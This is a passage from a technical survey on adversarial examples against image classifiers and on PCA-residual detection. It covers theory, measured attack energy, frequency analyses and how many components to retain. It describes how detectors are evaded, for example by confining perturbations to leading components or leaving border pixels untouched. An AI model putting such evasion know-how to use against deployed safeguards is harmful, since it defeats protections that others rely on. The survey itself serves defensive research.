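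Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on a three-layer network, using points on a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space and MNIST images of handwritten digits projected onto 32 principal components. When they divided the first layer's starting weights by larger factors, unrestricted attacks and attacks outside P both needed longer perturbations to succeed. The length needed for attacks inside P hardly changed, so the unrestricted attacks must have been using directions outside P.

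The first three steps of the argument also hold for deeper networks if the first layer is fully connected and training uses plain gradient descent, since each update to a first-layer neuron is still a multiple of the input. They fail for convolutional layers, which apply one small filter to many patches of an image. They also fail for Adam, a training method that rescales each coordinate of an update separately and can therefore move weights out of P. Most image classifiers use convolutions, and real images have small but nonzero variance in the tail, so the theorem describes an idealised case.

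### Offsets between clusters

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) argue that leftover starting weights are not the main cause of adversarial examples, because these weights stop mattering if training continues long enough. They rely on Lyu and Li's result that, once the training loss is low enough, the weights grow without limit and their direction approaches a solution in which each wi is a weighted sum of training points. Such a sum lies in P if all the training points do.

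This does not contradict Melamed and colleagues' result that ŵi never changes. The rest of wi grows, so the share of wi that lies outside P goes to zero. The output N(x0) also grows, and the length of the universal perturbation grows with it. But Melamed and colleagues point out that the training signal fades exponentially as the outputs grow, so training effectively stops once the smallest correct output reaches about log²(d).

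Haldar and colleagues propose a different source of sensitivity that remains after training converges. In their model, the data form K clusters. Each point has a signal in a subspace of s dimensions, which leaves a dimension gap of g = d − s. Each cluster also has its own random offset, with variance τ² per coordinate, and most of the offset lies outside the signal subspace. Trained weights are sums of training points, so they contain these offsets. Because the offset is the same for every point in a cluster, that part of the weights adds a constant to each neuron's input within the cluster. An attacker can change that constant by moving the input along the offsets.

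They prove that, for a typical clean point, some perturbation outside the signal subspace changes the prediction and has

- L2 norm of order s / (c√(K g τ²))
- L∞ norm of order s√(2 log 2g) / (c g τ)

where c is the share of clusters that belong to the smaller class. Their assumptions limit τ² to the order of s/d. If τ² = s/d, the L2 bound falls as the gap grows and levels off at the order of √s/(c√K), while the L∞ bound goes to zero.

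The same theorem also gives a perturbation inside the signal subspace, with L2 norm of order √(s / (c²K(2 + τ²))), which is about as small as the one outside or slightly smaller. The theorem therefore gives attackers with an L2 budget no reason to leave the subspace. It does give attackers with an L∞ budget a reason, because the L∞ bound inside the subspace stays well above zero as the gap grows. But in the paper's simulation, the L∞ size of attacks inside the subspace also went to zero. The paper attributes this to building the subspace from random directions, which spread the signal over every coordinate. The leading components of real photographs also involve many pixels, so the L∞ advantage of leaving the subspace may not carry over to them.

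In the simulation, which used 1,000 points and s = 100, the share of the unrestricted attack that lay in the signal subspace fell as d increased. Undirected noise would show the same trend, so this alone doesn't establish that the attack is disproportionately concentrated outside the subspace. Smaller starting weights and L2 regularisation improved robustness only slightly, so most of the weakness in this setting evidently did not come from leftover starting weights.

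The offsets pose a problem for Q that leftover weights do not. A defender who fits PCA to all the clusters together treats the differences between their offsets as ordinary variance and may keep those directions. In the simulation, the cluster means had a length of about 10 inside the signal subspace, and the offsets had a length of about 10 in one version and 1 in another. If there are only a few clusters, split evenly between the classes, the leading components follow the differences between cluster centres, including the offsets. These components would capture about half the energy of an attack along the offsets in the first version, but only about 1% in the second.

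Haldar and colleagues also widened the dimension gap in real images by adding a grey border to MNIST digits, which increases d without adding information. A border three pixels wide raises d from 784 to 1,156. As the border widened, convolutional networks became easier to fool, and the L2 norm needed to fool them fell before levelling off, as the theory predicts. The same pattern appeared under L∞ attacks on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Borders are an ideal case for Q because border pixels never vary in clean data, so any change to them goes entirely into the residual.

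In another experiment, they trained networks to tell dogs from churches in photographs at three resolutions. Increasing the resolution from 64 to 320 pixels a side raised d from 12,288 to 307,200, while estimates of the intrinsic dimension barely changed (one rose from 29 to 31). All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, but those trained at higher resolution were more vulnerable to L∞ attacks of the same size.

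Tanay and Griffin found that enlarging MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side did not make a linear classifier more vulnerable. The L2 norm of the perturbation needed to fool it on 99% of digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to image width, so the change per pixel stayed about the same. They had also added random noise to every pixel, which gives the extra dimensions some variance and discourages large weights there. Extra dimensions therefore seem to make a classifier vulnerable only in some cases, depending on the classifier and how it was trained.

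### The dimpled manifold model

Natural images lie near a curved surface, or manifold, rather than in a flat subspace. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that a network's decision boundary settles around this surface in two stages. Early in training, the boundary moves close to the whole image manifold, which the paper calls clinging. Later, it forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side.

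"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" proposes that networks learn a decision boundary that stays close to the data manifold and bends around the training examples in shallow dimples, because this is easier to learn than a boundary that cuts steeply through the manifold between classes. For shallow dimples to give confident predictions, the network's output must change quickly in the direction perpendicular to the manifold. An attacker can then cross the boundary by moving an input a short distance off the manifold.

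Plots of the boundary in two and three dimensions show both phases clearly. The evidence in high dimensions is less direct. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary dropped in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated. That fits the model, but the distance was already small before training.

Shamir and colleagues also measured how much of an attack lies along the manifold. They approximated the manifold near each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and reconstructs them. The attacks took many small gradient steps within an L2 budget. The energy shares below are the squares of the reported average length ratios. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

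| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold dimension | 16 of 784 | 128 of 3,072 | 3,584 of 150,528 |
| Attack energy along the manifold | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| Same share for undirected noise | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Share of the attack's effect from that part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Length needed when restricted to the manifold | 3.6 times | 6.2 times | 5.7 times |
| Length needed when restricted to perpendicular directions | 1.03 times | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |

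The last two rows compare each restricted attack with an unrestricted one.

The attacks were nearly perpendicular to the manifold, as undirected noise would be. On MNIST and ImageNet, they had more energy along the manifold than undirected noise. A network that is roughly linear near each image would also produce most of the other figures. If 3.2% of the gradient's energy lies along the manifold, as the CIFAR-10 ratio implies, an attack restricted to the manifold must be 1/√0.032, or 5.6, times as long as an unrestricted one; the measured figure is 6.2. For MNIST and ImageNet, the same calculation gives 3.7 and 5.5, close to the measured 3.6 and 5.7.

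The networks are therefore vulnerable off the manifold largely because so many directions lead off it. There is no sign that the gradient is much larger along those directions than along directions within the manifold. This is still encouraging for Q, because if an attack's energy splits between P and the tail roughly as undirected noise does, nearly all of it goes into the residual when k is small compared with d.

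Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images with correct labels, may change this. Shamir and colleagues expect it to deepen the dimples, so that the gradient turns more towards the manifold. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) similarly conjectures that adversarial training removes the decision boundary's tilt along low-variance directions and so confines gradients to the image manifold. In its experiments, adversarial examples for networks trained against stronger attacks lay closer to the manifold. If the same holds for P, a smaller share of an attack on a robust network would show up in Q, though the attack would also have to be larger to succeed.

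### Slow learning along low-variance directions

The explanations so far assume that low-variance directions don't help tell classes apart. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, consider the case where they do. Their example is a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most cases, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest birds, so the classifier also needs a low-variance feature, such as whether the animal has a beak.

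Gradient descent learns slowly along low-variance directions. The step size has to be small enough for the high-variance direction in which the loss curves most sharply, which makes it far too small for low-variance directions, where the loss is flatter. For logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, Haldar and colleagues prove that learning the weights along low-variance directions takes longer by a factor of order (σ∥/σ⊥)², where σ∥ and σ⊥ are the standard deviations along the high- and low-variance directions. If the variances are 9 and 0.01, the factor is 900. The loss can fall quickly to a low level before this slow phase begins, so training can look finished before the network has learned the weights along low-variance directions.

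A two-dimensional example shows the effect on attacks. In one class, the first coordinate is spread evenly from −1 to 9 and the second is 0.5. In the other, the first is spread evenly from −9 to 1 and the second is −0.5. At a retained variance level of 95%, PCA keeps one component, which holds 99.7% of the variance. This component is tilted about 5° from the first axis because the class with larger first coordinates also has the larger second coordinate. A classifier ax1 + bx2 classifies every point correctly only if b is more than twice a. At b = 3a, the gradient has 85% of its energy outside P, and the point (−1, 0.5) is only 0.16 from the boundary. With further training, b grows relative to a and that distance approaches 0.5.

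This account also predicts that attacks leave P, but they need not raise Q. The clean point (−1, 0.5) has Q = 0.34. The shortest attack on it lowers Q to 0.19 at b = 3a, and would lower Q to below 0.01 against a fully trained classifier. Q falls because the point's residual carries information about its class, and removing that information shortens the residual. For a point in the middle of its class, such as (4, 0.5), the shortest attack on a fully trained classifier would instead raise Q from 0.03 to 0.11. If PCA discards the cluster offsets, an attack along them can also shorten the residual, because it begins by cancelling the offset of the input's own cluster.

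Haldar and colleagues tested their explanation by training convolutional networks far longer than usual, on clean images only. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the training loss was close to zero after about 10 epochs, but accuracy under attack kept rising for up to 1,000. With a training method that adapts the step size to the curvature, accuracy against L∞ attacks of size 0.3 reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, accuracy against attacks of size 8/255 reached about 60% after training for up to 4,000 epochs. Networks with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales signals between layers, did not improve. The researchers suggest that batch normalisation leads training towards a different, less robust kind of boundary.

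The results are striking because clean training normally gives almost no robustness at these budgets. But all of them come from attacks using projected gradient descent. When the loss is almost zero, its gradient can become too small for the attack to follow, so some of the apparent robustness may be a failure of the attack.

### A rival explanation: oversized class regions

Salvatore and colleagues explain adversarial examples without giving the data subspace any special role. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of inputs that the network assigns to that class with high confidence, usually above 90%. To sample this set for cats, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network classifies the input as a cat with high confidence. Most of the results still look like noise to a person.

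For a standard CIFAR-10 network with no adversarial robustness, these samples had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. A region that extends in nearly every direction will pass close to almost any image, so a small change is enough to move the image into it.

They support this with a simple model in which the region is a filled ellipsoid of p dimensions, placed at random in the d-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is about

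(d − p)/6 + max(0, √(p/6) − R)²

where R is a typical radius. With d = 3,072 and the radii they chose, this falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. A squared distance of 50 is a length of 7, however, and the unrestricted attacks on CIFAR-10 that Shamir and colleagues measured had an average length of about 0.3. The model reproduces the trend but not the size of real attacks.

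Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds were more robust, and random points lay further from their manifolds. Even the most robust networks had manifolds with a dimension of around 250, measured by participation ratio. This is a correlation, and adversarial training might lower the dimension and improve robustness independently.

Salvatore and colleagues reject the idea that leaving the data manifold fully explains adversarial examples, because Stutz and colleagues had already found adversarial examples on the manifold. If a class region is equally close in all directions, the shortest path to it should divide its energy between P and the tail as undirected noise does. Shamir and colleagues measured about this split in ordinary networks, so their measurements can't distinguish between the explanations.

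The two accounts differ more for robust networks. Under the dimpled manifold model, the gradients of these networks should turn towards the image manifold. Salvatore and colleagues found that the leading directions of robust networks' perceptual manifolds matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance. This comparison is indirect because the samples were grown from noise, and gradients at real images could behave differently.

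### What the theorems leave open

These theorems don't rule out effective perturbations inside the subspace. Haldar and colleagues prove that such perturbations exist for their clustered data, and the attacks that Shamir and colleagues restricted to the manifold succeeded once they were four to six times longer. If directions outside P were the whole problem, projecting every input onto P before classifying it would solve the problem. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* cites two earlier studies in which reducing dimensions, for example with PCA, did not improve robustness as expected.

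A lower bound on the gradient outside P doesn't determine what share of an attack will lie there, because training can make the gradient inside P much larger and Melamed and colleagues give no upper bound on it. Even a share of 20% would be compatible with their theorem.

The proofs cover networks with at most two layers. Melamed and colleagues report similar behaviour in experiments with deeper networks, but the bounds do not apply to those networks because later layers can amplify or suppress the first layer's output.

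For curved data, Melamed and colleagues also pose an open problem about when a trained network has a small adversarial perturbation perpendicular to the data manifold at a given point. Even a complete answer would not show whether PCA can detect such a perturbation, because a direction can be perpendicular to the manifold and still lie inside P. For example, if clean data form a circle, an attacker who moves a point straight towards the centre moves it perpendicular to the circle but within the plane that PCA keeps, so Q remains zero.

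## Measurements on images: which components adversarial noise changes

Theory does not determine how much of an attack on a real image falls outside P. Researchers have run experiments on this since 2016, but mostly with variants of Q that use only the last few components or give them extra weight. The same noise can affect these scores and Q very differently.

### The whitened tail score

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested three collections of images: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which consists of 64-by-64 photographs. They whitened each image, dividing its coordinate ci along each principal component by that component's standard deviation:

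zi = ci / √λi

On clean images, every zi has a variance of about 1. The score is the variance, within a single image, of the zi from a chosen index onward. Hendrycks and Gimpel started at index 700 for MNIST (85 of 784 entries), 2,500 for CIFAR-10 (573 of 3,072) and 10,000 for Tiny-ImageNet (2,289 of 12,288).

They tried two attacks. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, moving every pixel value by the same amount, here about 10/255, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The iterative attack takes many steps of 1/255 with a penalty on the L2 norm. They kept an attacked image only if the network assigned it to a randomly chosen target class with more than 50% confidence. The AUROCs were:

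| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Iterative | 100% | 92.8% | 92.4% |

The whitened tail score is roughly the average of ci²/λi over the last components, so unlike Q, it magnifies changes along low-variance components, as a Gaussian likelihood does. In the earlier 100-dimensional example, suppose the first 40 of the 80 tail components have variance 0.02 and the last 40 have variance 0.0002. Undirected noise with energy 0.1 adds 0.001 to each squared coordinate on average.

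- Q rises by 0.08, or 0.45 clean standard deviations.
- The average of ci²/λi over the last 40 components rises from 1 to 6, or 22 clean standard deviations.

The whitened score would detect this noise almost every time, while Q would almost always miss it. The two scores also cover different components. Melamed and colleagues report that 216 components retain 95% of the variance on CIFAR-10 and 153 do on MNIST. At that level, Q adds up the remaining 2,856 or 631 coordinates, and the earliest of these dominate the sum because they vary most on clean images. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results are therefore good evidence that these attacks disturb the last components, but they don't show that Q would detect the attacks.

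Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector by adding a term to the iterative attack that kept the score within one standard deviation of the average for clean images. The search found no adversarial digit on MNIST and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images they tried. They took this as a sign that evasion is difficult, but the search could equally have been weak. Other researchers later evaded the detector by confining the changes to the leading components.

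### Border pixels on MNIST

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-examined ten detectors, including this one. They used their own attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change that makes the network choose a given wrong class. For each principal component, they compared the average absolute coordinate of clean images with that of attacked images.

On MNIST, they found, like Hendrycks and Gimpel, no difference along the first components and a substantial one along the later ones, which they traced to the way MNIST was made. Each digit sits in the middle of a larger black square, so pixels near the border are almost always zero. The last 74 components consist mostly of these border pixels and together hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. An attack that makes the border very slightly grey therefore produces an enormous whitened score. Those 74 components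 make up most of the 85 that Hendrycks and Gimpel used, which would explain why all their one-step MNIST attacks scored more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average.

An attacker can avoid this by leaving the border unchanged, as Carlini and Wagner point out. Q also gains much less from the border than the whitened score does, because it doesn't magnify small components. The 74 components are 12% of the 631 that Q sums at 95% retained variance, so they would supply about 12% of the rise in Q from undirected noise.

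On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images, and concluded that the detector works only on MNIST. Border pixels may not be the only reason the results differed between the datasets, because the attacks also differed greatly in size. The average L2 norm needed to fool their undefended networks was 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10, so the MNIST attacks had about 147 times as much energy (squared norm), spread over a quarter as many pixel values.

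### Conflicting results on CIFAR-10

A later detector did find a clear signal in CIFAR-10's last components. *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* takes an image's coordinates along the last 32 components and fits a probability density to these coordinates on clean images. An image with a low density raises the alarm. The paper justifies the choice with a bound. If the perturbation is independent of the image, the variance along component i grows by a factor of at most

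1 + ‖δ‖²/λi

The bound is largest where λi is smallest, so the last components offer the best chance of detection. A perturbation reaches the bound only if it lies entirely along one component. For undirected noise, which spreads its energy over all d components, the average factor is 1 + ‖δ‖²/(dλi).

On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, one-step attacks came much closer to the bound along the last principal component than Gaussian or uniform noise did. This suggests that these attacks put more than an even share of their energy into that component. The attacks that Shamir and colleagues measured, however, split their energy between the image manifold and the other directions roughly as undirected noise would.

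The full detector adds a second feature, based on how sharply the network's loss curves around the image. The detector's average AUROC over eight attacks on CIFAR-10 was 94.9%, compared with 88.5% for the component feature alone and 86.0% for the curvature feature alone. Fitting the same kind of density to the 32 leading components gave 50%, the same as chance.

The experiments used perturbations of very different sizes, which may explain why the detector's 94.3% result for Carlini and Wagner's own attack seems to contradict their finding. The table lists the CIFAR-10 results by L2 norm. The last column gives the estimated increase in Q from each attack, as a share of the clean average, with 95% of the variance retained.

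| Experiment | Attack | L2 norm | Result | Estimated rise in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | One-step, 10/255 | up to 2.17 | AUROC 100% | up to 46% |
| *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* | Three L∞ attacks, 8/255 | up to 1.74 | AUROC 99.9–100% | up to 29% |
| *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* | Carlini–Wagner | up to 1 | AUROC 94.3% | up to 10% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | Iterative | 0.43 | AUROC 92.8% | 1.8% |
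| Carlini and Wagner | Carlini–Wagner | 0.169 | No detectable difference | 0.3% |

(The norm of 0.43 comes from another of Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, with the same step size and penalty. The results for *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* include the curvature feature.)

The estimates assume that pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, which is about right for CIFAR-10. The total variance is then 3,072 × 0.0625 = 192, and the average clean Q is 5% of that, or 9.6. The estimates also assume that 93% of the attack's energy falls in the tail, outside P, as it would for undirected noise.

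Detection results were worse for smaller perturbations. Hendrycks and Gimpel's one-step attack could have up to 165 times as much energy as Carlini and Wagner's, which changed pixel values by only about 0.8/255 on average (root mean square). One reason is that Hendrycks and Gimpel required more than 50% confidence in the target class, while Carlini and Wagner looked for the nearest image that the network would misclassify, which leaves less noise to detect.

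Carlini and Wagner could also have missed a small difference because of how they compared the components. Suppose each of the last 573 components had variance 0.0001 on clean images, and their attack spread its energy evenly. The average absolute coordinate along any one component would rise by 4.5%, which would be hard to see on a plot. If the coordinates were independent and Gaussian, the average of ci²/λi over all 573 would rise by 9.3%, or about 1.6 clean standard deviations, which would give an AUROC of about 86%. Real coordinates are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower.

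The experiments therefore contradict one another less than they seem to. Noise near the usual 8/255 budget clearly shows up in CIFAR-10's last components, but noise from the smallest successful attacks may not. Q is less promising as a detector when PCA retains 95% of the variance. The natural variation between smooth and textured images could easily hide even a 29% rise in Q, and would certainly hide a 0.3% rise.

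Any score that relies on the last components also reacts to harmless noise. When *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to the clean test images, the full detector's AUROC for distinguishing these noisy images from attacked ones fell from 94.9% to 86.7%. At 32/255, it was 78.4%.

### Attacks restricted to a few components

In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) looked for the smallest successful perturbations within chosen sets of principal components, using several networks trained on datasets of small photographs, including CIFAR-10. For each image, Mouton used an iterative method called DeepFool to search for the nearest point on the network's decision boundary.

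One experiment restricted DeepFool to changing ten consecutive components at a time. Beyond about the thousandth component, it had trouble reaching the boundary without leaving the permitted range of pixel values. These networks were evidently not very sensitive to any ten of the components that vary least, although a perturbation spread over many of them could still add up. If an attack on CIFAR-10 favoured components between the 217th and the 1,000th, the part of the perturbation in those components would lie outside P at a retained variance level of 95%, but a score using only the last 32 or 573 components would miss it.

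DeepFool's perturbations were invisible when it could change every component, but easy to see when Mouton restricted the search to a few leading components. On CIFAR-10, the restricted perturbations blacked out parts of the object or altered its colour. The changes seem to have been visible because they had to be large to succeed. This gives some support to the claim in *Efficient detection of adversarial images* that attackers avoid the leading components because changes there would be visible.

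The idea that PCA can filter out adversarial noise still motivates new work. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) cites Hendrycks and Gimpel's finding as one reason for reducing images to a few components before classifying them. The paper compares ordinary PCA with sparse PCA, in which each component uses only a few pixels, on MNIST and a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Under strong attacks, accuracy fell faster with ordinary PCA than with sparse PCA. Changes outside P can't affect a classifier that receives only the leading coordinates, so those attacks must have succeeded through changes inside P.

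### Components of a single image

Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020), in *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, applied PCA to one image at a time. They treated the 224 rows of an ImageNet photograph as 224 data points, each with 672 numbers. They then removed components one by one, starting with the smallest, and gave each rebuilt image to the network until the network's prediction changed. Their detector uses how many components were left at that point and how confident the network still was in its original prediction.

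The experiments covered three networks and three attacks, with 100 attacked images for each combination and 128 clean images. A classifier trained on these pairs of numbers distinguished attacked from clean images with 94.81% accuracy. When it was trained on one combination of network and attack and tested on others, its accuracy averaged 93.36%. Unlike Q, the classifier needed attacked images for training.

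In *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022) repeated the experiment with 500 images and called the original results "highly optimistic". Test accuracy was 99% against the Carlini–Wagner attack but ranged from 58.5% to 86% against three others, depending on the attack's settings and the classifier. When they raised the L∞ budget of projected gradient descent from 0.01 to 0.05, accuracy with a linear classifier fell from 79.5% to 58.5%.

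This test probably measures how unstable the prediction is rather than the amount of noise, since a score for the amount of noise should improve as attacks get larger. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, and removing a few components is enough to move the image back across it. In Gupte and colleagues' main experiment, the first change in prediction was to the correct class for every image under this attack. A stronger attack moves the image further past the boundary, so the prediction is as stable as a clean image's. The detector in *Efficient detection of adversarial images* also relies on unstable predictions. It adds random noise along the least significant components and flags the image if the predicted class changes.

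Liu, Shi and colleagues also analysed single images in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) and found that attacks substantially change only a minority of an image's singular values. None of these single-image results determines how much of an attack lies outside a subspace fitted to many images.

### High and low frequencies

Many researchers describe adversarial noise by its frequency instead of its principal components. A low-frequency pattern changes slowly across the image, like a gradual shift from dark to light, while a high-frequency pattern alternates from pixel to pixel. The two descriptions are related because the leading components of photographs usually look like low-frequency patterns.

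A ring of four pixels shows why. Suppose each pixel has variance 1, neighbours have covariance 0.9 and opposite pixels have covariance 0.85. The principal components are then:

| Pattern | Frequency | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | none (uniform brightness) | 3.65 | 91% |
| (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2 | low | 0.15 each | 7.5% together |
| (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 | high | 0.05 | 1.25% |

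Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so images vary little along patterns that give neighbours opposite signs. If the covariance of two pixels depends only on their relative position and the image wraps around at its edges, sine and cosine waves are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Each wave's eigenvalue is the variance of the images at that frequency. In photographs, this variance falls as frequency rises, so PCA ranks low-frequency waves first.

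Real images fit this description only roughly, because they don't wrap around and their statistics depend on position. On MNIST, the last components are border pixels, whatever their frequency. Colour also complicates the order, because red, green and blue values usually rise together, so a smooth tint can have less variance than a finer pattern in overall brightness.

High-frequency adversarial noise would fall mostly in the tail, but *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) found that the frequency of the noise depends on the dataset. For ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10, the gradients that attacks follow were strongest at higher frequencies. For networks trained on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, they were strongest at low to middle frequencies. Adversarial training moved the CIFAR-10 gradients towards low frequencies and further concentrated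 the Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet gradients there. This fits the earlier conjecture that less of an attack on a robust network would show up in Q.

*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that the frequencies a network relies on matter as well as the dataset. On CIFAR-10, perturbations still did damage with either their low or their high frequencies removed. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) used wavelets (short, localised waves) to divide images into frequency bands. Across three datasets and four networks, attacked images differed most from clean ones in the upper part of the low-frequency bands.

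More recent measurements suggest that architecture matters too. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the high frequencies from clean and attacked images and compared how accurately networks classified them. They used four attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

- For convolutional networks, accuracy was nearly the same on clean and attacked images when only low frequencies remained. The attack's effect came from middle and high frequencies.
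- For vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another, a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points already appeared at low frequencies.

Maiya and colleagues measured where the gradient is strongest and found low to middle frequencies on Tiny-ImageNet. Chen and colleagues' different result for convolutional networks on the same dataset concerns which frequencies an existing attack needs in order to work, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. Papers also differ in where they set the boundaries between low, middle and high frequencies.

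Models that combine images with text are vulnerable to both low-frequency and high-frequency attacks. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), attacks restricted to low frequencies succeeded 79% of the time and attacks restricted to high frequencies 82%. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compared noise of equal strength at different frequencies and found that it did the most damage at the frequencies to which the model was most sensitive. The noise's frequency also depends on how the attacker generates it. For example, *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes a method that produces mostly low-frequency perturbations.

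The L∞ norm instead pushes attacks toward higher frequencies. Methods such as the fast gradient sign method use only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, and Maiya and colleagues note that this turns some low-frequency content into high-frequency content. For example, if the gradient is a smooth sine wave, its sign is a square wave with abrupt jumps, which has 81% of its energy at the original frequency and 19% at higher ones. This may partly explain why detectors that use the last components do so well against L∞ attacks.

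Even a low-frequency attack can lie mostly outside P, because P covers only a small part of the frequency range. If the 216 components that hold 95% of CIFAR-10's variance were exactly the lowest-frequency waves, divided evenly among the three colours, they would cover 72 patterns per colour, or roughly the lowest 8 or 9 of 32 frequencies in each direction. An attack with its energy spread evenly over the lower half of the frequencies in each direction would use 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 patterns, and 72% of its energy would fall outside P. An attack restricted to the lowest quarter would use only 192 patterns, all inside P, and would leave Q unchanged.

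## Choosing how much variance to retain

If the defender keeps too few components, the residual still contains directions along which normal data vary a lot, and this variation hides the attack. If the defender keeps too many, P captures part of the attack, and that part no longer adds to Q. Retaining 95% of the variance is a popular choice, but it can be much too low or much too high.

### A detectability index

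Dividing the average rise in Q from independent noise by the standard deviation of Q on clean Gaussian data gives a detectability index, the number of clean standard deviations by which the noise raises Q:

detectability index = ‖δ⊥‖² / √(2(λk+1² + … + λd²))

Both parts of the ratio shrink as k grows, so an extra component improves detection only if the bottom shrinks faster than the top.

Suppose the data have 100 dimensions. Five components have variance 10, fifteen have variance 1 and the remaining eighty have variance 0.01, for a total of 65.8. Noise of norm 1 in a random direction puts an average of 1% of its energy into each component. The last column of the table uses a limit at which 1% of clean points cause false alarms.

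| Components kept | Retained variance | Average rise in Q | Standard deviation of clean Q | Detectability index | Noisy points flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76.0% | 0.95 | 5.48 | 0.17 | 1.4% |
| 18 | 95.7% | 0.82 | 2.00 | 0.41 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 0.80 | 0.126 | 6.3 | 99% |
| 35 | 99.0% | 0.65 | 0.114 | 5.7 | 97% |
| 60 | 99.4% | 0.40 | 0.089 | 4.5 | 83% |

A defender who chooses the smallest k that retains 95% of the variance will keep 18 components, and the detector will be almost useless. The tail still includes two components of variance 1, which hold only 3% of the total variance but contribute 99.6% of the sum of squared tail variances. That sum determines how much Q fluctuates. Retaining these two components as well removes 0.02 of the rise in Q but cuts the standard deviation of Q almost 16-fold.

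Beyond 20 components the index falls slowly, in proportion to √(d − k), because all the remaining variances are equal. Keeping 40 components too many therefore lowers the index by less than a third, whereas keeping two too few ruins the detector. This asymmetry depends on the noise being undirected. If an attacker's noise lay entirely in components 21 to 35, keeping 35 components would remove it from Q.

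The best k depends on the gap in the spectrum, here the drop from 1 to 0.01 after the twentieth component. The percentage of variance retained at that gap depends on the leading variances, which don't affect Q once the defender keeps those components. If the five largest variances were 100 instead of 10, the best k would still be 20, but it would retain 99.8% of the variance. A 95% rule would stop at 5 components, and even a 99% rule would stop at 16, where the index is 0.30.

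Keeping one more component multiplies the index by (1 − a)/√(1 − b), where a is the component's share of the perturbation's off-subspace energy and b is its share of the sum of squared tail variances. For small a, this is an improvement if b is more than about 2a. Undirected noise has the same average energy in every tail component, so for such noise a component is worth keeping if its squared variance is more than about twice the tail's average squared variance.

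For undirected noise, the defender can find the best k from the eigenvalues alone. The size of the noise doesn't affect the choice, because doubling it multiplies the index by four at every k. Computing the index for every k is safer than stopping at the first peak, since a spectrum with several gaps can have several peaks. Replacing √(2Σλi²) with the measured standard deviation of Q on held-out clean data is also safer, because real tail coordinates are neither Gaussian nor independent.

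### Component counts on real images

Melamed and colleagues report that retaining 95% of the variance takes 153 of 784 components on MNIST and 216 of 3,072 on CIFAR-10. This leaves 80% of the dimensions outside P on MNIST and 93% on CIFAR-10. Undirected noise would divide its energy in the same proportions, so P absorbs little of it at this level. The clean variation that remains in the tail is a bigger problem.

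The reported component counts for 90% retained variance, 86 on MNIST and 98 on CIFAR-10, allow a rough estimate of what the defender gains by retaining 95% instead. On CIFAR-10, components 99 to 216 hold 5% of the total variance, and the remaining 2,856 hold the last 5%. The first group has fewer components and larger variances, so it must supply at least half of the sum of squared tail variances at the 90% level. Retaining that group lowers the standard deviation of Q by at least 29% under the Gaussian formula and loses only 4% of the off-subspace energy of undirected noise. The detectability index therefore rises by at least 36% on CIFAR-10 and, by the same calculation, at least 28% on MNIST.

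Whether retaining more than 95% of the variance would help further depends on how the variances are distributed within the tail, which these counts do not determine. For photographs, the variances have no clear gap at which to set the cutoff.

Al-Najjar and Megyeri (2022), in *PCA improves the adversarial robustness of neural networks*, list component counts for higher levels as well:

| Dataset | Source | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
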